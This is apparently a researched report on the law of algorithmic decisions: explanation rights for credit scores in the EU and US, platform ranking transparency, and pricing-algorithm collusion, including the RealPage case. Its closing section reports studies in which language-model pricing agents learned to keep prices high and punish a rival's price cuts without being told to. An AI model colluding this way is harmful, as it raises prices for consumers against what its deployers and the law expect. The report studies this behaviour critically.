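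The Court held that a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges as seeing a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank would then have to explain the refusal, but a bank that buys a score does not usually know how the agency made it. The agency does know, but it would not have to explain anything. The Court had suspended CK's case in December 2022 to wait for this ruling, and without it her questions about what an explanation must contain might never have needed an answer.

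SCHUFA also made Article 22 stricter for lenders. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the Court read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual never invokes it. An agency or lender can make a decision covered by the article only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

The word "strongly" limits this right. A lender whose staff consider the score alongside payslips and bank statements, and often overrule it, can say that a person decided, and then neither Article 22 nor the duty to explain the logic applies. A lender whose staff approve whatever the score suggests has a much weaker argument, but an applicant can't tell which kind of lender she is dealing with. The requirement of a significant effect also limits the right. Paying €15 extra for headphones hardly compares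 with being refused a loan, so the shopper in the earlier example probably could not use Article 15(1)(h) to have her price explained.

### The other European rules, and when they start

A newer EU law, the Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, covers some decisions that the GDPR misses. It applies to most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not to mortgages. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18 lets the borrower ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. She can also give her own view and have a person review the result. She has these rights even if the processing was not the sole basis of the decision. A lender that rejects her must also tell her if it used automated processing and how to contest the outcome.

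Member states had to apply their versions of these rules from 20 November 2026. In a country that has missed the deadline, a borrower generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private bank. The directive would not have helped CK, because a phone service paid for month by month is not credit under its definition.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lets people ask for an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The organisation that used the system must explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. The right would also cover cases where a loan officer relied on a score but made the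 final decision herself. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it fills gaps left by the GDPR.

The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association. The delay covers credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is debatable whether the delay also covers Article 86, because that article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems but applies only to systems that count as high-risk. A borrower who wants an explanation in December 2026 should rely on the GDPR and, for a consumer loan, her country's law implementing the directive.

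### Reasons without the logic

The American rule is older and simpler. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, requires a lender to notify applicants of adverse action, such as a refusal, within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Citing internal policy or her failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

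The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires little explanation from lenders. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. But the reasons given must be the real ones. If the scoring system marked an applicant down for the age of her car, the notice must list it, even if she sees no connection with repaying a loan.

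Regulation B has a clear advantage over the GDPR because it requires lenders to give reasons whether a machine or a person made the decision. If an applicant passes the automated score and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. An American lender therefore can't avoid explaining a refusal by having a human make the final decision.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, adds duties when the lender used outside information. If a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains. The lender must also disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These disclosures don't replace the reasons ECOA requires. The act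 also requires the lender to state that the reporting company did not make the decision and can't explain it, which is close to the opposite of what the Court of Justice held in SCHUFA.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) applied these rules to machine learning. It warned that a lender cannot excuse itself because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). A lender therefore can't lawfully use a model to refuse credit if it cannot tell which factors caused the refusal. A second circular, 2023-03 (Federal Register, 2024), dealt with the bureau's sample forms, which list common reasons for refusal. Lenders could not just tick the nearest one, and a vague reason such as "purchasing history" would probably not be enough if the refusal was based on particular kinds of spending.

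The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau explained that guidance should reduce the burden on companies and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It also called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". Both circulars still appear on the bureau's list of withdrawn guidance.

Regulation B did not change, and most of what the circulars contained follows from it. The commentary still requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe the factors they scored, even when a model is hard to interpret. The appendix to the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, still warns against ticking the closest item on a form. Lenders have gained room to argue about how detailed their reasons must be, because the 2023 circular demanded more than the commentary does. They also have less reason to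 fear the bureau, though applicants can still sue under ECOA.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but on other points. From 21 July the regulation no longer recognises the "effects test", according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. That test let applicants challenge a neutral-looking criterion because it disproportionately excluded, for example, Black borrowers. Notices can still help applicants correct an error or show that a lender intentionally treated them differently, but they are now less useful for showing that the criterion itself is unfair.

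### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law that would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, but the state repealed it before it took effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) recounts complaints from the federal government and industry that the law was too prescriptive. Its replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, focuses on transparency. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, so a lender isn't exempt merely because an employee made the final decision.

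Colorado's new AI law requires notice to consumers, an explanation of an adverse outcome within 30 days, and human review, with civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). The state has since adopted detailed rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they extend to decisions about existing loans and specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

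The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions made from that date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

### One refusal, two notices

Suppose a woman applies in early December 2026 for a loan of €2,000 from a bank in Vienna or $2,000 from a bank in Denver. Either bank buys a score from a credit agency and refuses everyone who scores below 600. The agency calculates her score by adding up points for five facts about her.

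| Factor | Her data | Her points | Average for applicants who narrowly passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 5 months | 40 | 100 | −60 |
| Card debt as a share of her limit | 85 per cent | 60 | 110 | −50 |
| Missed payments in two years | One | 100 | 130 | −30 |
| Age of oldest account | 9 years | 175 | 140 | +35 |
| Credit applications this year | None | 165 | 130 | +35 |
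| Total | | 540 | 610 | −70 |

The Denver bank has to pick its principal reasons. Regulation B accepts several methods, and one is to take the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who narrowly passed. That gives the first three rows. The bank could also compare her with all applicants, which might put card debt first. Its notice would read roughly like this:

> We have refused your application for a $2,000 loan. Our main reasons are your length of residence, your card balances relative to their limits, and missed payments. We used a credit score of 540, which the agency named below calculated on 1 December. The same three factors lowered that score. The agency did not make this decision and cannot tell you why we made it. You have 60 days to ask the agency for a free copy of your report, and you may dispute any errors in it.

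The bank would add the credit reporting agency's contact details, the range of possible scores, and a standard paragraph about discrimination that names the federal agency supervising the bank.

In Vienna, under the directive's rules, the bank would tell her that it had refused the loan after automated processing, and that she could ask for a person to assess her and contest the result. To learn how the agency had scored her, she would write to the agency under Article 15(1)(h). A good answer would be:

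> We gave you a score of 540, and the bank refuses applicants below 600. We used five facts: you have lived at your address for five months, you owe 85 per cent of your card limit, you missed one payment in the past two years, your oldest account is nine years old, and you have not applied for other credit this year. When we compared you with people who narrowly pass, the first three facts counted against you and the last two counted in your favour. If you had owed less than 30 per cent of your limit, you would have scored 610. If you had lived at your address for two years, you would have scored only 595. You may correct these facts, give us your view, ask for a person to review the score, and contest it.

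The Denver notice lists length of residence first. A reader might reasonably conclude that she should wait a couple of years and apply again, but if nothing else had changed, she would fail by five points. The Vienna letter shows that paying down her card would have been enough. It is more useful mainly because the agency chose a helpful counterfactual. The agency could instead have told her, truthfully, that she would have passed after five years at the same address, without mentioning the card.

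The Denver notice will reach her without a request, but she will get the Vienna letter only if she knows she can ask for it. Neither lists the points behind her score of 540, so she can't recalculate it. If she doubts the score in Vienna and the agency calls its points table a trade secret, the agency must show the table to the data protection authority or a court. If the agency had used a neural network, there would be no such table, and someone would have to test whether the calculation used to produce the reasons and the counterfactual was faithful to the network.

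## What must platforms reveal about how they rank products and sellers?

EU law gives sellers, shoppers, advertisers, auditors and researchers some view of how platforms rank products and sellers, though each group sees different information. Ranking differs from a loan refusal, where the lender owes reasons to one applicant. A marketplace that puts a pair of headphones on page four of its search results hasn't refused anyone, but the manufacturer will sell very few of them.

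Large platforms typically build these lists with machine learning. *Regulating Gatekeeper Artificial Intelligence and Data* (Hacker, Cordes and Rochon, 2023) gives the example of a search for shoes on Amazon, where a trained model weighs many factors to order the offers. Platforms often personalise the results too, so two shoppers who type the same words may see different lists.

### Why the order matters

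Shoppers can't compare thousands of offers themselves. Grochowski, Jabłonowska and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Transparency and Explainability for EU Consumer Protection* that they rely on search engines and marketplaces to do it for them, and that these intermediaries tend to be monopolies or close to it. The European Commission's investigation of Google's shopping results found that the first general search result received about 35 per cent of clicks, while the first result on page two received about 1 per cent. Part of this gap exists because good results rise to the top, but moving the same result from first to third place still cut its clicks by about half.

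People may choose highly ranked products because they take a high position as a sign of merit, or because they stop looking before they reach the others. In a 2018 study, Raluca Ursu used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some visitors hotels in random order. Hotels near the top got more clicks, but once visitors had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. In that market, the order mostly affected which hotels people looked at. A notice that the top offer isn't necessarily the best would do little for a shopper who never scrolls down to the others.

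A platform that also sells its own goods has a reason to rank them above its rivals' goods. If it puts its own headphones first, shoppers may miss a better pair, and the rival manufacturer loses sales for reasons unrelated to its product. Consumer law deals with the harm to shoppers and competition law with the harm to rivals, but both depend on someone finding out how the platform chose the order.

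### Google Shopping and the Buy Box

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service over rivals. Investigators had to establish how Google placed each service on its results page. Google's general search algorithms tended to push comparison sites down, and even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on page four. Google didn't apply those algorithms to its own service, which it displayed in a box with pictures at or near the top.

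The Commission objected that Google exempted itself from part of its ranking formula, so it didn't need to reconstruct the whole formula. The Commission's evidence included Google's internal documents, traffic figures and the results of about 1.7 billion searches. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024.

When several sellers offer the same headphones, Amazon displays one offer next to the purchase buttons, in what sellers call the Buy Box. The FTC alleged in a 2023 lawsuit that about 98 per cent of purchases on Amazon go through it. In November 2020, the European Commission opened an investigation into Amazon's selection rules. It had to learn which offers the software considered, how the software compared them, and which sellers qualified for Prime, Amazon's fast-delivery programme. It took the preliminary view that these rules unduly favoured Amazon's own retail business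 and the sellers who paid Amazon to store and deliver their goods.

A ranking formula can favor Amazon without containing any term for "sold by Amazon". If the formula rewards Prime delivery, and Amazon decides who qualifies for Prime, the delivery criterion gives Amazon the advantage. An investigator who searched the code only for Amazon's name would miss this.

Amazon settled in December 2022 by making binding commitments to treat all sellers equally when choosing the winner, and to show a second offer if one differed enough in price or delivery. An independent trustee monitors compliance. Because of the settlement, the Commission never made a final finding that Amazon had broken the law, and the public never saw the formula.

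### What sellers can find out

The Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation has applied since July 2020. It protects businesses that reach customers through online platforms and search engines, whether or not those services dominate a market. Under Article 5, a marketplace must state in its terms and conditions the main parameters that determine ranking and why they matter more than others. A search engine must publish its main parameters and their relative importance. Both must explain whether a business can pay for a better position. Neither has to publish its algorithm or details that would help sellers manipulate the results.

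Article 7 requires a marketplace that treats its own products differently from those of other sellers, for example in ranking, to describe the difference. The marketplace may continue the practice, but the headphone manufacturer at least learns about it before signing up.

The main parameters are easy to state when a ranking follows a short points formula. Hacker and colleagues argue that Article 5 is much harder to satisfy when the ranking comes from a neural network. Engineers can roughly estimate which factors led to one particular result, called a local explanation. But Article 5 arguably demands a global explanation of which factors matter most across all results, and that is technically much harder to produce.

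A price ranking can go wrong if, for example, a marketplace lists headphones cheapest first but treats next-day delivery as a €20 discount for shoppers who have usually paid for speed, and ignores delivery speed for everyone else. Suppose one seller charges €79 with slow delivery and another charges €89 with next-day delivery. Shoppers who have usually paid for speed see the €89 offer first, because the site treats it as costing €69, while everyone else sees the €79 offer first.

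If a quarter of shoppers like speed, next-day delivery is worth €5 on average. The marketplace could truthfully say that price is the main parameter and delivery a minor one. A seller who relied on the average would conclude that faster delivery can't make up for a €10 price difference, even though it would put their product first for one shopper in four. This model has only one interaction between two factors, but a neural network can have a great many, and a short list of parameters will leave out most of them.

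### The repeal that has not passed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the P2B Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal has not become law, so Articles 5 and 7 still apply as of December 2026. *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026) reports that the Commission considers large parts of the regulation made redundant by the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms generally, and sees little practical use for the rest.

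*Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, an informal position paper by Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands, accepts that some provisions overlap but opposes a full repeal. Most platforms are too small to be covered by the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and without Article 7 of the P2B Regulation they could quietly disadvantage sellers who compete with them. The four governments add that some of their authorities have received a notable number of complaints about ranking and favouritism. Under the P2B Regulation, each country can act on such complaints itself, while the DSA leaves supervision mainly to the country where the platform is established.

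The Commission's redundancy argument is reasonable for the list of ranking parameters, because the DSA requires many platforms to publish a similar list. The argument is much weaker for Article 7, which has no real substitute where a platform falls outside the DMA.

The Council represents the member states, and the country holding its presidency drafted a compromise. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, explains how the compromise differs from the Commission's proposal.

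| P2B provision | Commission's proposal | Presidency's compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking parameters (Article 5) | Repeal | Keep |
| Disclosure of favouritism (Article 7) | Repeal | Keep |
| Clear terms and notice of changes (Article 3) | Repeal | Keep |
| Disclosure of clauses that stop sellers offering better terms elsewhere (Article 10) | Repeal | Repeal |
| Rules on suspending sellers, and internal complaints (Articles 4 and 11) | Keep until the end of 2032 | Keep until the end of 2032 |
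| Enforcement by member states (Article 15) | Keep until the end of 2032 | Keep |

In June the presidency kept this compromise and added a review every three years, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported the next day that negotiations would start once the European Parliament also had a position, which he expected in February. The two institutions would then have to agree on a common text.

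### What shoppers can find out

Shoppers have had similar rights since May 2022, when 2019 amendments to EU consumer law began to apply. Article 6a of the Consumer Rights Directive requires online marketplaces to explain the main parameters behind their search results, and the relative importance of those parameters, in a section that shoppers can easily reach from the results page. Hacker and colleagues note that the preamble to the amendments rules out disclosure in individual cases, so every shopper gets the same general description, even though the article's wording could suggest that shoppers may ask about their own searches.

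The amendments also changed the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive so that a marketplace commits an unfair commercial practice if it omits the ranking parameters. Its competitors can then sue it. Hacker and colleagues regard such lawsuits as one of the most effective incentives to comply, which seems plausible, since a rival has far more money at stake than any one shopper. Platforms must also clearly label results that sellers have paid to move up, for example as "sponsored". This label is more useful to shoppers than a list of parameters in one respect, because it applies to the particular offer they are looking at.

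Article 27 of the DSA extends the duty to recommendations, such as a feed of videos or a row of "products you may like". A platform must state in its terms which criteria matter most in choosing what to suggest and why, and must describe any options for changing them. If it offers several ways of ordering the results, users must be able to switch between them directly. Small companies are generally exempt. Article 38 also requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option that does not use profiling. A shopper who suspects that her purchase history determines what she sees can select that option and compare the two lists without technical knowledge.

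Data protection law might entitle her to more, if a ranking affects her significantly enough to trigger the right to an explanation that CK relied on. Hacker and colleagues argue that the effects of some rankings add up to this threshold, because people who use Google every day in almost every area of life can hardly escape its influence. A single search might also qualify if it concerned insurance, or what to do about a poison. To accept the cumulative argument, a court would have to find that many trivial effects can amount to a significant one, which goes considerably further than the decided cases on credit refusals.

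### What the Digital Markets Act adds

Under the P2B Regulation, a platform may favour its own products if it discloses this. Article 6(5) of the DMA forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products or services above similar ones from other companies, and requires them to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to their rankings. Gatekeepers are companies that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on their services to reach customers. In Google Shopping, the Commission had to define a market and prove that Google dominated it, but it can enforce Article 6(5) without doing either.

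The DMA doesn't define "fair". Hacker and colleagues propose interpreting the term through competition law and the rules on standard-essential patents, which owners must often license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. They also consider the DMA's penalties more important than its content, much of which repeats older transparency duties. A gatekeeper that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20 per cent for a repeat offence.

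Google was again an early target. In March 2025 the Commission told its parent company, Alphabet, that in its preliminary view Google Search still treated Google's own services, such as shopping and flight search, more favourably than those of rivals.

Advertisers know what they want from an advertisement and how many clicks it received, but only the platform has full access to the data and software, as Grochowski and colleagues explain. Gatekeepers must therefore give advertisers, on request, free daily information about the prices and fees they paid and how these were calculated. Advertisers can also demand the data they need to check an advertisement's performance themselves. The headphone manufacturer can use this information to judge whether a sponsored position was worth the money, but not to find out why its unpaid listing is on page four.

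Article 15 covers the data about shoppers that may shape a personalised ranking. A gatekeeper must give the Commission an independently audited description of how it profiles consumers, and the Commission passes it on to the European Data Protection Board. The public gets only an overview, from which the company may leave out trade secrets. An official can learn from the full description that a marketplace predicts how much its customers are willing to spend, but the gatekeeper need not disclose there whether that prediction moves expensive headphones up the list.

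Software that shops on a customer's behalf could fall outside these rules. The DMA takes its definitions of online intermediation services and search engines from the P2B Regulation. An intermediation service's provider must have a contract with the retailer, but Göhsl points out that an AI agent can buy headphones on a retailer's website without such a contract. A chatbot that answers without referring to websites may not count as a search engine either. The agent still decides which headphones the customer considers, and it may show her only one pair.

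Göhsl argues that repealing the P2B Regulation would leave the DMA without these definitions, and that legislators should take the opportunity to write better ones. The Commission's proposal would keep the two definitions until the end of 2032, and the presidency's compromise would keep them indefinitely, so the problem is less urgent than it sounds. Updating them would be just as worthwhile if the regulation survived.

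### Auditors and researchers

A seller who reads that "price, availability and customer reviews" determine the ranking cannot tell whether the list is accurate. Under Article 37 of the DSA, the largest platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including those on recommender systems, and must have access to all the data and premises it needs. An auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. If the result is not fully positive, the company must either adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify its refusal.

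The company still chooses and pays the auditor. It may also remove confidential information from the published report, so outsiders can read the auditor's conclusion about a ranking disclosure but may be unable to check the tests behind it.

Article 40 lets researchers apply for internal data from the largest platforms to study questions of their own choosing. They apply through the national regulator, which must first confirm that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. Detailed rules for these applications took effect on 29 October 2025. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU. The Act's list of such risks includes harm to consumer protection but not harm to competition as such, so an economist who wants to know whether a marketplace favours its own brand would do better to propose a study of whether shoppers are misled.

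The procedure is simpler for data that anyone can already see on a platform, such as public posts and view counts, and researchers at non-profit organisations can use it too. On 5 December 2025 the Commission imposed the first fine under the DSA, €120 million on X, formerly Twitter, for three violations. X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, and its application process put further obstacles in their way. X had also failed to maintain a usable archive of advertisements, and had misled users with the blue tick it sold as a mark of verification.

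The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the advertising archive and researchers' access. X challenged the decision before the EU's General Court in February 2026, and such cases often take years. The Commission had already extended a separate investigation of X's recommendation system in January to cover X's switch to a system that uses the AI model Grok. The fine did not concern ranking, but researchers need to collect posts in bulk to work out which ones a platform promotes.

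### Comparing disclosures with behaviour

Amazon's ranking has received the closest outside scrutiny. In 2019 an Amazon lawyer told a US congressional committee that the company's algorithms predict what customers want to buy, regardless of the seller. Two years later The Markup, a news organisation, ran 3,492 popular product searches on the site and trained a model to predict which product would come first. The best predictor, ahead of star rating and number of reviews, was whether the product was an Amazon brand or exclusive to Amazon.

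Chiara Farronato and colleagues reported similar results in 2023 with a different method. They recruited shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded the search results they saw. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar observable characteristics. This advantage was 30 to 60 per cent as large as that of sponsored products.

Neither study proves that Amazon deliberately promoted its brands. Amazon knows how often shoppers buy a product after clicking on it and how often they return it, while the researchers could only compare what appeared on the page. If Amazon's batteries sell unusually well for their price and rating, a ranking that ignored the brand would still put them near the top. Someone would have to change only the brand in Amazon's own system and rerun the search to find out whether the brand affects the ranking.

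When platforms file records with a regulator, researchers can check them against the platforms' other disclosures. The DSA requires platforms to submit a statement to a public database whenever they remove or demote a user's content. Amaury Trujillo and colleagues compared all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. A remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The researchers found this without access to any algorithm, but they could not tell which of two conflicting accounts was correct.

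## What do competition authorities need to see to judge a pricing algorithm?

When two shops charge €94 for the same headphones, a competition authority has to work out whether they set that price separately or together. The best evidence is often outside the pricing software, in contracts, messages and records of the data that rivals feed into a shared system. An authority most needs to look inside the software when nobody agreed on anything and the programs learned to keep prices high by themselves, which is also the case competition law is least prepared for.

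Algorithmic collusion occurs when rivals' pricing software coordinates and raises prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between people. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the concept to around 2015. The term covers at least four situations that call for different evidence.

### Four ways to keep the price at €94

The managers of two shops might agree by email not to undercut each other and set their pricing software accordingly. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Trod, an online seller of posters, £163,371 for such a deal with a rival on Amazon. The messages prove the agreement and the software's settings show that the sellers carried it out, so nobody has to understand a model.

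Or both shops might buy pricing software from the same supplier, which receives confidential sales figures from each and recommends a price to both. Lawyers picture this as a wheel, with the supplier as the hub, the shops as the spokes, and any agreement among the shops themselves as the rim. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech, Glad, the head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, says these cases depend on whether there is a rim. If there is, the court can condemn the arrangement as price-fixing without studying its effects on the market. Otherwise, each shop has only bought software, and the court weighs the benefits against the harm.

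Glad contrasts three rulings. In December 2024, a court in Seattle allowed a case against Yardi, a supplier of rental software, to proceed. Two other courts dismissed cases about hotel software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the competitors themselves. To find such an agreement, an authority needs the contracts, a record of whose data went where, and evidence that each competitor knew its rivals were supplying data on the same terms.

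Software can also signal to a rival. One shop's program might post €99 at three in the morning, when hardly anyone is buying, and withdraw the price if the other shop doesn't follow. In 1992 the Justice Department accused eight American airlines of doing something similar through a shared fare database, by announcing fare increases with a future start date and withdrawing or changing them if rivals didn't match them. All eight had settled by the end of 1994. The useful evidence is a timestamped log of every posted price, including prices that no customer could have paid, and any document that explains why the company posted them.

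Finally, each shop might independently install a program, tell it to maximise long-run profit, and never contact the other. If the programs learn that price cuts are unprofitable, the authority will find no messages or shared data, so it would have to show how each program responds when its rival cuts the price.

### What the RealPage case turned on

RealPage is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. The US Department of Justice and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the allegations and the settlement that RealPage accepted on 24 November 2025.

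Two of RealPage's products used confidential records from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. A landlord who followed the software's rent recommendations was therefore relying on data that rivals would normally have kept private. The landlords also met at events for users of the software, where they allegedly discussed pricing strategy and trends drawn from confidential data. The government alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align rents and spoke of a rising tide that lifts all ships.

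Some of the alleged alignment came from rules called guardrails, which overrode the model. The software calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' data. It would not recommend a rent below the floor, but it could recommend one above the ceiling. Suppose the floor for a flat was $1,900 and the ceiling was $2,200. If the model calculated $1,850, the landlord would see $1,900, but if it calculated $2,300, the landlord could see $2,300.

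Machine learning had a narrower role. RealPage's newest product used three trained models to predict how likely prospective tenants were to apply for a flat or current tenants were to renew. Other parts of the software turned these predictions into a rent. The government objected to the data that RealPage put into the models and to the rules that people had written around them. It didn't allege that the models had learned to collude on their own.

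The accusations therefore rested mostly on contracts, data flows, meetings and design choices. Investigators had to learn how the guardrails worked, but they could have learned this just as well from an engineer or an internal manual as from the code. Nobody knows whether the evidence would have persuaded a court, because RealPage settled before trial. Fortune (2025) reported that the company paid the government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

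Authorities also need to check that RealPage keeps to the settlement. When the software recommends a rent, it may now use only the landlord's own confidential data and public information, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease. Its existing models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state. Landlords must set the limits on price changes themselves, and the limits must let prices fall by as much as they can rise.

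A tenant can't tell from a quoted rent whether RealPage trained its model on leases eleven or thirteen months old, and an expert who saw only the software's recommendations probably couldn't either. RealPage must therefore give the Justice Department, on request, documents describing how it trains the software and how the software determines prices. The department may also inspect the code and the pseudocode, a more readable outline of the program. For three years, a monitor chosen by the department and paid by RealPage can interview employees and collect records. In this case, access to the inside of the system matters more for policing the remedy than it did for bringing the accusation.

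A federal judge in North Carolina approved the government's settlement with RealPage in a final judgment of nearly 40 pages, WSOC-TV reported. *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (MLex, 2026) reported the approval on 18 May. Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords, and *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes the settlements that a court in Tennessee has since approved.

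Other claims against RealPage continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states rejects RealPage's argument that the federal settlement left them with nothing to sue over. The District of Columbia is separately suing RealPage and several landlords, and a judge there has cancelled the 29 March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

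### Programs that learn not to compete

High prices can last without an agreement between sellers. Suppose two headphone shops each sell ten pairs a day at €94. The headphones cost them €50 a pair, so each shop earns €440 a day. If one shop cuts its price to €89 and sells 16 pairs, it earns €624, a gain of €184. Suppose the rival's program then drops its price to €79, the first shop follows, and each sells eleven pairs a day. Each now earns €319 a day, €121 less than at the start, so two such days more than cancel the gain. A program that encounters this response often enough will stop cutting prices, even without an instruction to keep them high.

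Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could learn this by trial and error. They used a method called Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation. In the basic version there were two sellers and 15 possible prices, and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 225 situations with 15 choices in each, or 3,375 scores. After each period the program updates the score of the price it has just tried:

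new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + δ × best score in the next situation)

α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets the weight given to future profit. Because of δ, a price cut that earns well today but provokes a low price from the rival tomorrow gets a poor score. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually did so less often. They couldn't communicate and had no prior information about the market.

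Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They measured the result as Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN), where π is a seller's average profit once the programs have settled, πN is profit under ordinary competition, and πM is profit if the sellers acted as a monopoly. A value of 0 per cent means full competition and 100 per cent means perfect collusion. Across the settings they tried, Δ was between 70 and 90 per cent.

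Calvano and colleagues examined the programs' strategies because high prices alone would not have shown collusion. The programs might have been bad at finding more profitable prices. When one seller cut its price, the programs punished it temporarily, then gradually returned to the old price. When the researchers sharply reduced the weight the programs gave to future profits, by lowering δ to 0.35, the extra profit fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent, as expected if the threat of punishment was keeping prices high. Collusion weakened as the researchers added sellers, but remained substantial with three or four.

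The main objection is that the programs take too long to settle. At the midpoint of the settings, they needed about 850,000 periods. A shop that changed its price every minute would wait about 590 days, and a rival could exploit its program in the meantime. Calvano and colleagues deliberately chose a slow method and reported that prices began to rise much earlier.

Newer methods can reach a collusive outcome faster. The programs in Frick (2026), *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, can do so within 50,000 periods, or about 35 days at one price a minute. In 36 per cent of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Where prices were high without such punishments, a cut would typically have raised profit by only hundredths of a per cent, so the programs would have gained little by learning to make one.

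### Sellers that use language models

A language model doesn't need a training period in the market, because its developer has already trained it on large amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had separate copies of GPT-4 set prices for two sellers in runs of 300 periods. Each copy received past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority and didn't mention cooperation or retaliation.

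The researchers compared two versions of the instructions and ran each 21 times. One version repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, while the other said that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily choose between these wordings without suspecting that the choice affects prices.

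To find out why, Fish and colleagues read the models' notes and found concerns about price wars. Because such notes might not reflect the real reason for a decision, the researchers tested whether changing them changed prices. They rewound the simulation, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by about the same amount.

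The punishments were mild, however. When one seller cut its price by €1, the other cut its own in the next period by about 10 cents under the first instructions and about 2 cents under the second. These responses are consistent with a strategy of punishment, but an authority would need a lot of data to detect a 2-cent response in a real market.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the first instructions. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. By Calvano's measure the extra profit was about 43 per cent, well below the Q-learning programs' result. In other work, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

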